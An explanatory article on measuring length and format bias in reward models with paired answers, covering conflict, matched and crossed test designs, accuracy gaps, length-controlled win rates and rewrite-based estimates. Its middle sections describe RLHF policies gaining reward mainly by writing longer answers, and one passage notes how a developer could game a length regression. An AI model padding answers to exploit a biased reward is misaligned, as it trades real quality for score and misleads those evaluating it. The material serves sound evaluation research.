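# Testing reward models for length and format bias with paired answers, and whether few-shot exemplars reduce it

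## What is a reward model, and when is its preference for length or format a bias?

A reward model scores a language model's answer, or picks the better of two answers, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use reward models because a language model in training produces far more text than people could read and grade. Many reward models are known to favour answers that are longer, or that have more lists, bold text and headings, even when the content is worse. Researchers test for this bias by giving the reward model pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and counting how often it picks the better one. PreferenceHack, a benchmark published in 2025, also supplies a small set of labelled examples before the test, to check whether they can correct the bias without retraining.

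Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes it, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a copy of the language model on those comparisons to predict which answer a person would choose. This copy is the reward model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the original model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards, except that the reward model has to be learned from human choices, including mistaken ones.

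The same scores are also useful without training a policy. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one prompt and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Developers can also use a reward model to grade the answers of other models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists instruction following, reasoning and safety among the areas where reward models provide the training target.

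### Scalar scores, judges and the probability of "Yes"

The usual design is the scalar reward model, which engineers train on preference pairs and which outputs one number per answer. They take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its final internal state, and the layer turns that state into a score r. To connect scores with human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A over answer B as

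$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the annotator chose, which pushes its score above the rejected answer's. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. The formula also doesn't account for why an annotator chose an answer. If annotators picked longer answers somewhat more often, a model can reduce its training error by giving longer answers higher scores, which is one way it can become biased toward length.

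An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to name the better of two answers. It needs no further training, although developers can train a model for the task. *GRAM* (2025) describes a trained version that receives the instructions, the prompt and both answers, and predicts a single token that labels the winner. A scalar model scores each answer separately, and the answers are then compared by subtracting one score from the other.

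A third method scores an answer with a language model that has no special layer. The tester shows the model one answer, asks a yes-or-no question about it, and takes the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with a model trained on correct and incorrect solutions that had this question attached. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), the paper that introduced PreferenceHack, applies the same method to general models without such training, using a question about whether the response meets a stated criterion. The score lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the model's confidence, which a bare verdict does not.

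How a model is asked to judge answers can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of model. The same paper tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles text and images, on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The model was right 72.0% of the time when it chose between the two answers without being given examples. When the score was the probability of "Yes", it was right 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing (50%). A poor result on this kind of test may therefore come from the scoring method, which is worth checking before blaming the model.

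### Where labelled examples can go

A few-shot exemplar is one of a small number of labelled pairs that show a model which answer it should prefer. In-context learning is a model's use of exemplars in its prompt, with no change to its weights. (Activation steering, an alternative, changes the model's internal activations while it runs.)

A tester can easily give an LLM judge exemplars because the judge's whole input is free text. For example, the tester can write out eight pairs of answers, each followed by the correct verdict, and then a ninth pair for the model to judge. Exemplars work the same way when the score is the model's probability of answering "Yes", except that each exemplar can be a single answer followed by "Yes" or "No".

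An ordinary scalar reward model has no separate place in its input for exemplars. It takes one prompt followed by one answer, and in training, all of that input was part of the conversation being scored. Exemplars placed before the prompt would look like more of that conversation, and nothing in the training data links an exemplar's label to the score the model outputs. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, describe such models as "static once trained".

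They also built an exception, a model that keeps the linear layer and adds a second output for confidence. It trains from the start with between one and sixteen demonstrations before the pair, so it learns to use them. *Relic* (2025), which concerns Indian languages with little training data, also adds examples to the prompt that a reward model scores. So a linear layer does not rule out exemplars. But the ordinary scalar model, the most common kind of reward model, is not trained to use them, so a success with exemplars in a judge's prompt does not carry over to it.

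### What counts as a bias

Length bias means favouring an answer because it is longer, beyond what its content justifies. Format bias means doing the same because of lists, bold text, headings or similar layout. Judging what the content justifies is difficult, but the surface features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text.

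A longer answer may contain more information. Someone who asks how vaccines work will probably learn more from four paragraphs on the immune system than from one sentence, so a reward model should score the four paragraphs higher. A numbered list suits a recipe, because a cook follows the steps in order and can easily lose their place in a block of prose, but it adds nothing to the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" A preference for lists could be right for the recipe and a bias for the question about Australia, so the average score of answers with lists isn't enough to diagnose format bias.

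Annotators sometimes prefer the longer answer, and corrections for length bias that ignore this can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results that Bu and colleagues published in 2025 on two ways of removing length from a reward model: balancing the training data by length, and giving length a separate output. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

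*One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore rejects global neutrality towards length as a goal. Its test uses grade-school mathematics, where one can lengthen or shorten a solution without changing whether it is correct; the verbose correct solutions average 477 words. Length should not affect the reward between equally correct answers, and verbosity alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. In other fields, equally correct answers can differ in how much they explain, and a reader may reasonably want the explanation. The tester then has to hold all the content fixed, not only its correctness, which is much harder.

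### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its quality plus 0.006 per word. The correct answer is 1.0 higher in quality, but the wrong one is 200 words longer. The extra words add 200 × 0.006 = 1.2 to the wrong answer's score, so it scores 0.2 higher overall. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the correct answer is preferred is then sigmoid(−0.2), or about 0.45. Without the reward for length, it would be sigmoid(1.0), or about 0.73.

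| Extra words in the wrong answer | Score of correct minus wrong | Probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| −200 (the correct answer is longer) | +2.2 | 0.90 |
| 0 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| 100 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| 167 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 400 | −1.4 | 0.20 |

The bias per word is the same in every row, but it reverses the order only when the wrong answer is more than about 167 words longer (1.0 divided by 0.006). A model can therefore have a consistent length bias and still rank most pairs correctly, if most pairs are close in length or far apart in quality. In the top row, the bias favours the correct answer. A tester who collected only pairs like that would overestimate how well the model judges quality, because part of the score gap comes from length.

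The 0.45 is the model's estimate of how people would choose, not the rate at which the model makes mistakes. A paired test picks the higher-scoring answer, as a best-of-N sampler does, so this model gets this pair wrong every time.

In real reward models, the value of an extra word probably varies with the topic and shrinks as the answer grows. The additive form is still a reasonable first approximation for scalar models, because their last step is a weighted sum of internal features, and features that track length can contribute to that sum. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) relies on this structure to reduce length bias by editing only the weights of the linear layer.

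### From a biased score to a wordy policy

A reward model that adds 0.006 to the score for each extra word is a more serious problem when the score is used for selection or training than when it only grades finished work. Suppose that the answers a policy writes to one prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 and, independently, in length with a standard deviation of 100 words. Length then contributes a standard deviation of 0.6 to the score, more than quality does, so a best-of-N sampler will choose mainly by length. Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the policy, and adding 100 words, which raises the score by 0.6 on any prompt, is easier to learn than writing better content.

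In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on the datasets WebGPT (questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They then compared the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. The share of the improvement that was unrelated to length was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

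Next they replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length, which they set above the starting model's average. Policies trained on length alone beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. Since 50% means no improvement, the length-only reward reproduced three-quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets.

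A preference for long answers among the evaluators may explain part of this result, but not all of it. The evaluators were language models standing in for human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that this measure may have its own length bias. However, when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer on average than those of the policies trained on length. The gain from training on length also mostly disappeared on those two datasets, with win rates falling to 53% and 51%, when they removed the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. They hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the policy has to fill the extra length with description. If so, the length-only reward indirectly led the policy to add some real content,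 and length was partly a legitimate signal even here. Still, reward models trained on between about 20,000 and 100,000 preference pairs guided the policy hardly better than a word count.

Those were small models from 2023, but recent work has also found a connection between score and verbosity. Liu and colleagues edited a reward model based on Mistral-7B to depend less on surface features. They then used the original and edited versions to select among N answers and to train two small policies. Claude Sonnet 5, the independent evaluator, found less unnecessary verbosity with the edited version and about the same quality. The evaluator is itself an LLM judge, so the finding is subject to the same problem under study. Taken at face value, it suggests that much of the extra length came from the reward model's bias and added little that the evaluator valued.

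## How can pairs of answers reveal the bias and measure its size?

A single score doesn't show which features of an answer produced it. If a tester gives a reward model two answers to the same prompt and controls how they differ, the higher score is evidence of what the model rewards. Testers use four designs for these pairs, and the quality of the evidence depends on the design. A model that looks unbiased under one design can look badly biased under another.

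### Naturally occurring pairs

The cheapest pairs are answers that different language models have already written, with a label for the better one. Much of the chat portion of RewardBench works this way. For 100 of its prompts, Lambert and colleagues took the better answer from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Other pairs set answers with a rating of 10 on MT Bench, a test of conversation, against answers with a rating of 1. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher:

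$$A = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r_{\text{better}} > r_{\text{worse}}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

An answer from GPT-4 Turbo differs from one by Alpaca 7B in correctness, detail, tone, layout and much else. High accuracy on such pairs shows that the reward model agrees with the labels, but it could have relied on any of these differences. In unadjusted preference data, length alone is a fair guide to the label. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used test pairs from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of them, so always choosing the longer answer would give 58% accuracy.

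Lambert and colleagues knew about this problem and designed RewardBench so that the preferred answers would be about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. In one subset of 95 pairs, the stronger and the weaker model wrote answers of the same average length, and more than ten reward models still got over 90% of the pairs right. Those reward models must have used something other than average length, perhaps the content or some other mark of the stronger model, such as the layout of its answers. Where the preferred answers are shorter, a bias toward short answers would raise a reward model's score. Natural pairs are a reasonable way to check how often a reward model agrees with people on typical material, but a poor way to find out why it agrees.

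### Conflict pairs

In a conflict pair, the worse answer has a surface feature that the better answer lacks, so a model can't favor both quality and the feature. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer is one sentence explaining that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the longer, wrong one 4.66. Without the extra clause, the wrong answer scored 4.47. The factual error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, while the extra clause, which added almost nothing to the content, raised it by 0.19.

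PreferenceHack consists of conflict pairs, for which the usual measure is accuracy. Suppose a model picks the better answer in 322 of 920 pairs, or 35%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a result this low means that the model is favoring some feature that is more common in the worse answers.

A result above 50% is harder to interpret. A model that scores 65% might be accurate on content but biased toward length, or mediocre on content with no length bias. Measuring its accuracy on pairs of equal length can separate these cases. If the model scores 90% on those pairs, the extra length in the wrong answers lowers its accuracy by 25 points. If it still scores 65%, length probably isn't the problem.

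Accuracy on conflict pairs also depends on how much the two answers differ in length and quality. The imaginary reward model that adds 0.006 per word gets a pair wrong only when the bonus for the extra words is larger than the better answer's lead in quality. Accuracies from two sets of conflict pairs are therefore comparable only if the gaps in length and quality are similar.

Conflict pairs have a more serious weakness when used to test whether a correction worked. If the better answer in every pair is shorter, a model that has switched from preferring longer answers to always picking the shorter one will score 100%, the same as a model that correctly judges answers by their content.

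### Matched-content pairs

A tester can instead remove the difference in quality. A matched-content pair has the same content in two lengths or two formats, and an unbiased model should show no preference between them. The measure is the win rate of the longer or more formatted version, with ties counting half:

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

If the formatted version wins 130 of 200 pairs, ties 20 and loses 50, its win rate is (130 + 10) / 200, or 70%, counting each tie as half a win. Without bias, the win rate would be 50%, and a rate well below that would mean the model is biased against formatting. An LLM judge should be given each pair in both orders, since it may also favour whichever answer comes first.

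The win rate shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. The model that adds 0.006 per word would have a 100% win rate for the longer version in matched pairs, even if the versions differed by only ten words. The difference in score would be 0.06, too little to overturn any real difference in quality. For a scalar reward model, the average score difference is therefore also worth reporting, alongside the typical score difference between good and bad answers. By that comparison, the extra clause about Schrödinger's cat had a large effect, because it outweighed the factual error 19 times over.

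Matched pairs can't show whether a model judges content at all, because a judge that chooses at random has a 50% win rate, just like a perfect one. They are also difficult to make, especially for length. To remove formatting, a tester can delete the asterisks and heading markers and leave every word in place. But a 300-word version of a 100-word answer needs 200 more words. If those words repeat the first 100, a reader has good reason to dislike them, and if they explain something, the content is no longer the same. Neutral padding may not exist, so "matched content" at two lengths is an approximation at best.

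### Crossed tests

A crossed test includes some pairs in which the better answer has the surface feature and some in which it doesn't. The best-known example is RM-Bench, for which Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the answers. For chat questions, they prompted it to insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. In the safety pairs, one answer complies with the request and the other refuses.

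GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues kept these as the most elaborate version. They then had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to produce a detailed version in plain text, and summarise the plain text to produce a concise version. Each prompt therefore has three better and three worse answers, which make nine pairs:

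| Style of the better answer | Worse answer concise | Worse answer detailed | Worse answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the better answer has the more elaborate style. Hard accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, which are the conflict pairs. Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style and the model can only judge them by content.

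The overall score averages all nine cells, so it can hide a bias completely. A judge that always picked the more elaborate style would get 100% on the easy pairs, 0% on the hard pairs and, if it guessed when the styles were equal, 50% on the normal ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, but the three separate accuracies would reveal the bias. One model in the 2024 results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it favored plainer answers. On the hard pairs alone, it would have looked like the best judge of content among the top 20 models.

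Three imaginary judges show how the designs differ. One always picks the longer answer, one always picks the shorter, and one judges only the content and never makes a mistake.

| Judge | Conflict pairs (worse answer longer): accuracy | Matched-content pairs: win rate of the longer version | Crossed test: accuracy when the better answer is longer | Crossed test: accuracy when the better answer is shorter |
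|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the shorter answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Judges content only | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Conflict pairs identify the judge that picks longer answers, but the other two judges both get perfect scores. Matched-content pairs and crossed tests both distinguish all three. The crossed test is more informative because it also distinguishes a judge of content from one that chooses at random, which would score 50% in both of the test's columns.

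RM-Bench tests every style at each level of quality, but none of its versions is both concise and in Markdown. The Markdown version is also the longest. For correct mathematics answers, the average length rises from 319 tokens (concise) to 500 (detailed) and 720 (with Markdown). A reward model that prefers the Markdown version may be responding to the formatting, the length or both. A full design would include short and long versions, each with and without Markdown.

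Shortening an answer also changes its content. GPT-4o's summaries cut correct chat answers from 351 tokens to 40, so they must leave a lot out. Some hard pairs in the chat section therefore compare a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a detailed one of several hundred that contains an error. Labelling the correct answer as better is right if correctness comes first, as it usually should for factual questions. But a model that scores the long answer higher may be giving too much weight to useful detail as well as to length.

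### The accuracy gap

The two columns for the crossed test lead directly to a measure of bias, the difference between them:

$$G = A_{\text{better is longer}} - A_{\text{better is shorter}}$$

A judge that ignores length has a gap of 0, one that always picks the longer answer has a gap of 100 points, and one that always picks the shorter has a gap of −100. On RM-Bench, subtracting hard accuracy from easy accuracy gives the equivalent gap for style.

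A tester can also compute the gap from ordinary preference data by separating the pairs in which annotators preferred the longer answer from those in which they preferred the shorter, as Zhao and colleagues did. Their standard reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, was right on 80.7% of the longer-preferred pairs and 56.9% of the shorter-preferred pairs, a gap of 23.8 points. After a correction for length, the two figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, a gap of 7.9 points. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 70.1% to 69.8%, so a tester could not have detected the reduction in bias from overall accuracy alone.

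Sorting natural pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer won produces two groups with different prompts and answers, so the pairs in which the shorter answer won may simply be harder. RM-Bench largely avoids this problem because every prompt appears in every cell of the grid.

Biased labels can also make the gap misleading. For example, the longer answer might be better in 500 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter answer in the other 500. If annotators wrongly chose the longer answer in 100 of the pairs where the shorter one is better, the labels would favour the longer answer in 600 pairs and the shorter in 400. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 500 of the 600 labels (83%) and all of the 400, a gap of −17 points. Adjusting a reward model until its gap on this data was zero would therefore leave some length bias in place.

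### Correlation between reward and length

Many papers report how closely reward tracks length across a set of answers. Spearman's rank correlation is a common choice. The tester ranks n answers by length and again by reward, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each answer, and computes (when there are no ties)

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The method needs no labels or matched pairs, which is largely why it is popular.

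The Spearman correlation (ρ) between length and reward overstates the bias when longer answers are better. Suppose five answers have 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 words, and a reward model whose scores depend only on quality ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, where 5 is the best. The length and reward ranks differ for two answers, by one place each, so the sum of the squared differences is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, even though the model has no length bias. A correlation of 0.9 would be strong evidence of bias only if the tester had already established that quality was unrelated to length in the sample.

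A single coefficient also hides the shape of the relation between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to the rewards of their uncorrected model and found that it rose steeply, in a nearly straight line, up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some places sloped slightly downward. The correlation in a given sample would therefore depend heavily on how many short answers the tester included. The curve is also a reason to doubt corrections that subtract a fixed amount per word.

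### Holding length fixed with a regression

If longer answers are often better, a tester can try to estimate which answer the judge would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, a test of chatbots. A chatbot and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and an LLM judge gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. At the time, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

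Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

$$P = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The θ terms represent each model's general quality. L is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional word counts for less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate from the remaining terms.

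For example, ignore the instruction term and suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1 and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot is sigmoid(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%, so the chatbot appeared better than the baseline only because it wrote more.

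To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told chatbots to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. With those instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, this improvement was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

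A developer could game a regression like this by truncating every answer on which a chatbot does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and removing the length term would raise the chatbot's score. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the chatbot's quality first.

### Does the judge reward length or information?

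The regression can't tell whether length earned a higher rating by itself or through the information that came with it. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose to divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

$$\text{quality} \;\propto\; \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how much the answer contains that the prompt doesn't already determine. On this account, length raises an answer's rating mainly because longer answers carry more information.

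They varied desirability and entropy in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as both writer and judge. First they prompted it for biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic answers while keeping entropy about the same, and these answers' win rate against its normal ones fell well below 50%. Then they asked for concise or detailed answers, without any instruction that would affect desirability. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the normal ones and detailed answers won 65.8%, in line with their entropy. In the clearest test, they pasted the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The tripled answer lost to the single copy more often than it won.

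The pasted answers are evidence that this judge doesn't simply count words. They are weaker evidence that it gives no credit for length, because an answer that repeats itself three times is obviously defective, and the penalty for repetition could outweigh a bonus for length. In the other comparisons, length and entropy rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Entropy also measures how much information an answer contains, but not whether the reader needed it. A detailed answer to a simple question has high information mass, but preferring it may still be a length bias.

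The same ambiguity affects a result that Hu and colleagues present as length bias. Ten reward models gave GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers an average score of 1.16, its normal answers 3.23 and its detailed answers 4.09. Hu and colleagues' account of quality implies that some of this increase is a reward for information rather than length.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it differs from human preferences. Human evaluators preferred the concise answers in 10.8% of comparisons, but the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. With a third prompt, for relevant, logical and detailed answers, the human rate was 66.7% and the length-controlled rate was 49.4%. In both cases the uncorrected win rate was closer to the human rate.

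This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the regression failed. The evaluators judged the answers as written, while the regression estimates what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long. If people value the information in a longer answer, the two results should differ. The result also doesn't contradict the high correlation with Chatbot Arena, which concerns how 38 models rank, not how one model does under different prompts. A length-controlled rate is useful for ranking chatbots without rewarding wordiness, but it poorly predicts which of two particular answers a person would like.

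Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, controls for length when choosing the comparison instead of correcting for it afterwards. They prepared reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each answer with a reference from its own band. The judge's win rates then came within about 1.1 percentage points of the human ones for all three prompts. They also used AdapAlpaca to re-examine models trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this training raised the win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 points on AdapAlpaca. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Length seems to have accounted for a third of the smaller model's improvement and about a sixth of the larger one's.

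### Rewriting an answer once, and then again

A more direct approach is to take an answer, change only its length and see how the reward changes. In the language of causal inference, the average of that change over many answers is the average treatment effect of length:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{\text{long}}) - R(x, y_{\text{short}})\big]$$

Here R is the reward, x is the prompt, and the two versions of y are identical except for length. A tester can have a language model write the missing version, but language models also change other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes almost every time it rewrites a text, even when told to change nothing else. If the reward model gives lower scores to text with spelling mistakes, the tester will wrongly attribute the effect of the corrections to length.

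Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. For an answer that starts out short, GPT-4o first lengthens it and then shortens the result. The two possible estimates are

$$\text{single rewrite} = R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{original})$$

$$\text{double rewrite} = R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{lengthened, then shortened})$$

For an answer that starts out long, the steps are reversed. In the double-rewrite estimate, GPT-4o has rewritten both texts, so both have correct spelling and GPT-4o's usual tidy style. Those side effects cancel out in the subtraction, leaving the difference in length.

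Reber and colleagues checked this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole set, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more spelling mistakes, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

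They also print eight randomly chosen answers from a set of explanations for laypeople, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. An untidy, lower-case answer about the history of video games scored 0.1167, its longer rewrite scored 0.1546, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened again scored 0.1474. The single-rewrite method compares the longer version with the original and gives a length effect of 0.038. The double-rewrite method compares the two rewrites and gives only 0.007, so most of the improvement came from tidying up. Averaged over the eight answers, the single-rewrite effect is 0.019 and the double-rewrite effect is 0.002. The longer version scores higher in all eight cases by the first method and in five by the second. Eight answers are far too few to establish the size of the bias, but they show how much the estimate can depend on the method.

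Across several reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than the naive method, which subtracts the average reward of short answers from that of long ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluations. This is plausible for studies that compare averages or correlations across unrelated answers, but it doesn't account for cases where a reward model prefers a wrong sentence because of an added clause, as in the Schrödinger's cat example.

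RM-Bench falls in between. Its plain version is one rewrite away from the original Markdown answer, and its concise version is two rewrites away. Side effects of rewriting should mostly cancel on the diagonal of the grid, where both answers were rewritten the same way. They don't cancel in the easy and hard cells, so some of the apparent effect of style there could come from other changes that GPT-4o made.

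Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right estimate on average if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, and if they add to the reward separately from the attribute under study. The first condition is reasonable for spelling but more doubtful for length, because GPT-4o has to invent material to lengthen an answer and discard material to shorten it. The estimate therefore includes the value of whatever GPT-4o adds, which may be padding or real information. The method removes the accidental effects of rewriting, but it can't settle the question that Hu and colleagues raise.

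### How many pairs are enough?

All of these measures come from a limited number of pairs, so they vary by chance. If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the accuracy on n independent pairs is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 920 conflict pairs and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/920, or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.2 points, either way. A score of 52% could therefore easily be due to chance, but 35% is far too low for chance to explain.

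A crossed test needs roughly four times as many pairs to measure the accuracy gap as precisely as a conflict test measures its one accuracy. If the same 920 pairs are split into 460 where the better answer is longer and 460 where it is shorter, each accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.3 points. The gap between them has a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6.5 points either way.

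Tests of a correction can be more precise than these figures suggest, because the tester usually runs the same pairs before and after. Only pairs whose verdict changes affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a correction turns 60 wrong verdicts out of 920 into right ones and 30 right verdicts into wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 30/920, or 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 point. If the tester treated the two runs as unrelated samples, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, and the improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

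The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt are not. RM-Bench makes nine pairs from each prompt, so a reward model that misinterprets one prompt may get all nine wrong. The chat section has only 129 prompts, so the 95% interval for a single cell of its grid is about 8.6 points either way when accuracy is near 50%. Averaging three cells from the same prompts narrows the interval, but by less than tripling the number of prompts would.

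## How strongly do reward models show these biases, and where do they come from?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art reward models averaged only 46.6% accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. But in their results table, 46.6% is the score of a single model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy of the nearly 40 they tested. Among the top 20 models, hard accuracy ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%, and 13 scored below 50%. The mean for those 20 was 46.0%, which is close to the reported average only by coincidence.

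These models were better at judging content than the hard pairs alone suggest. The top 20 averaged 69.8% when both answers had the same style and 83.1% on the easy pairs, where the better answer was more elaborate. Their accuracy was 37 points lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. Most of the models could often recognise the better answer, but they weighted style heavily enough to reverse many of those judgements.

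### Newer scores on the hard pairs

The BiasReducer paper (Liu et al., 2026) tested five scalar reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs, Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench before applying any correction.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% | 73.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
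| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% | 63.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% | 70.1% |
| Mean | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |

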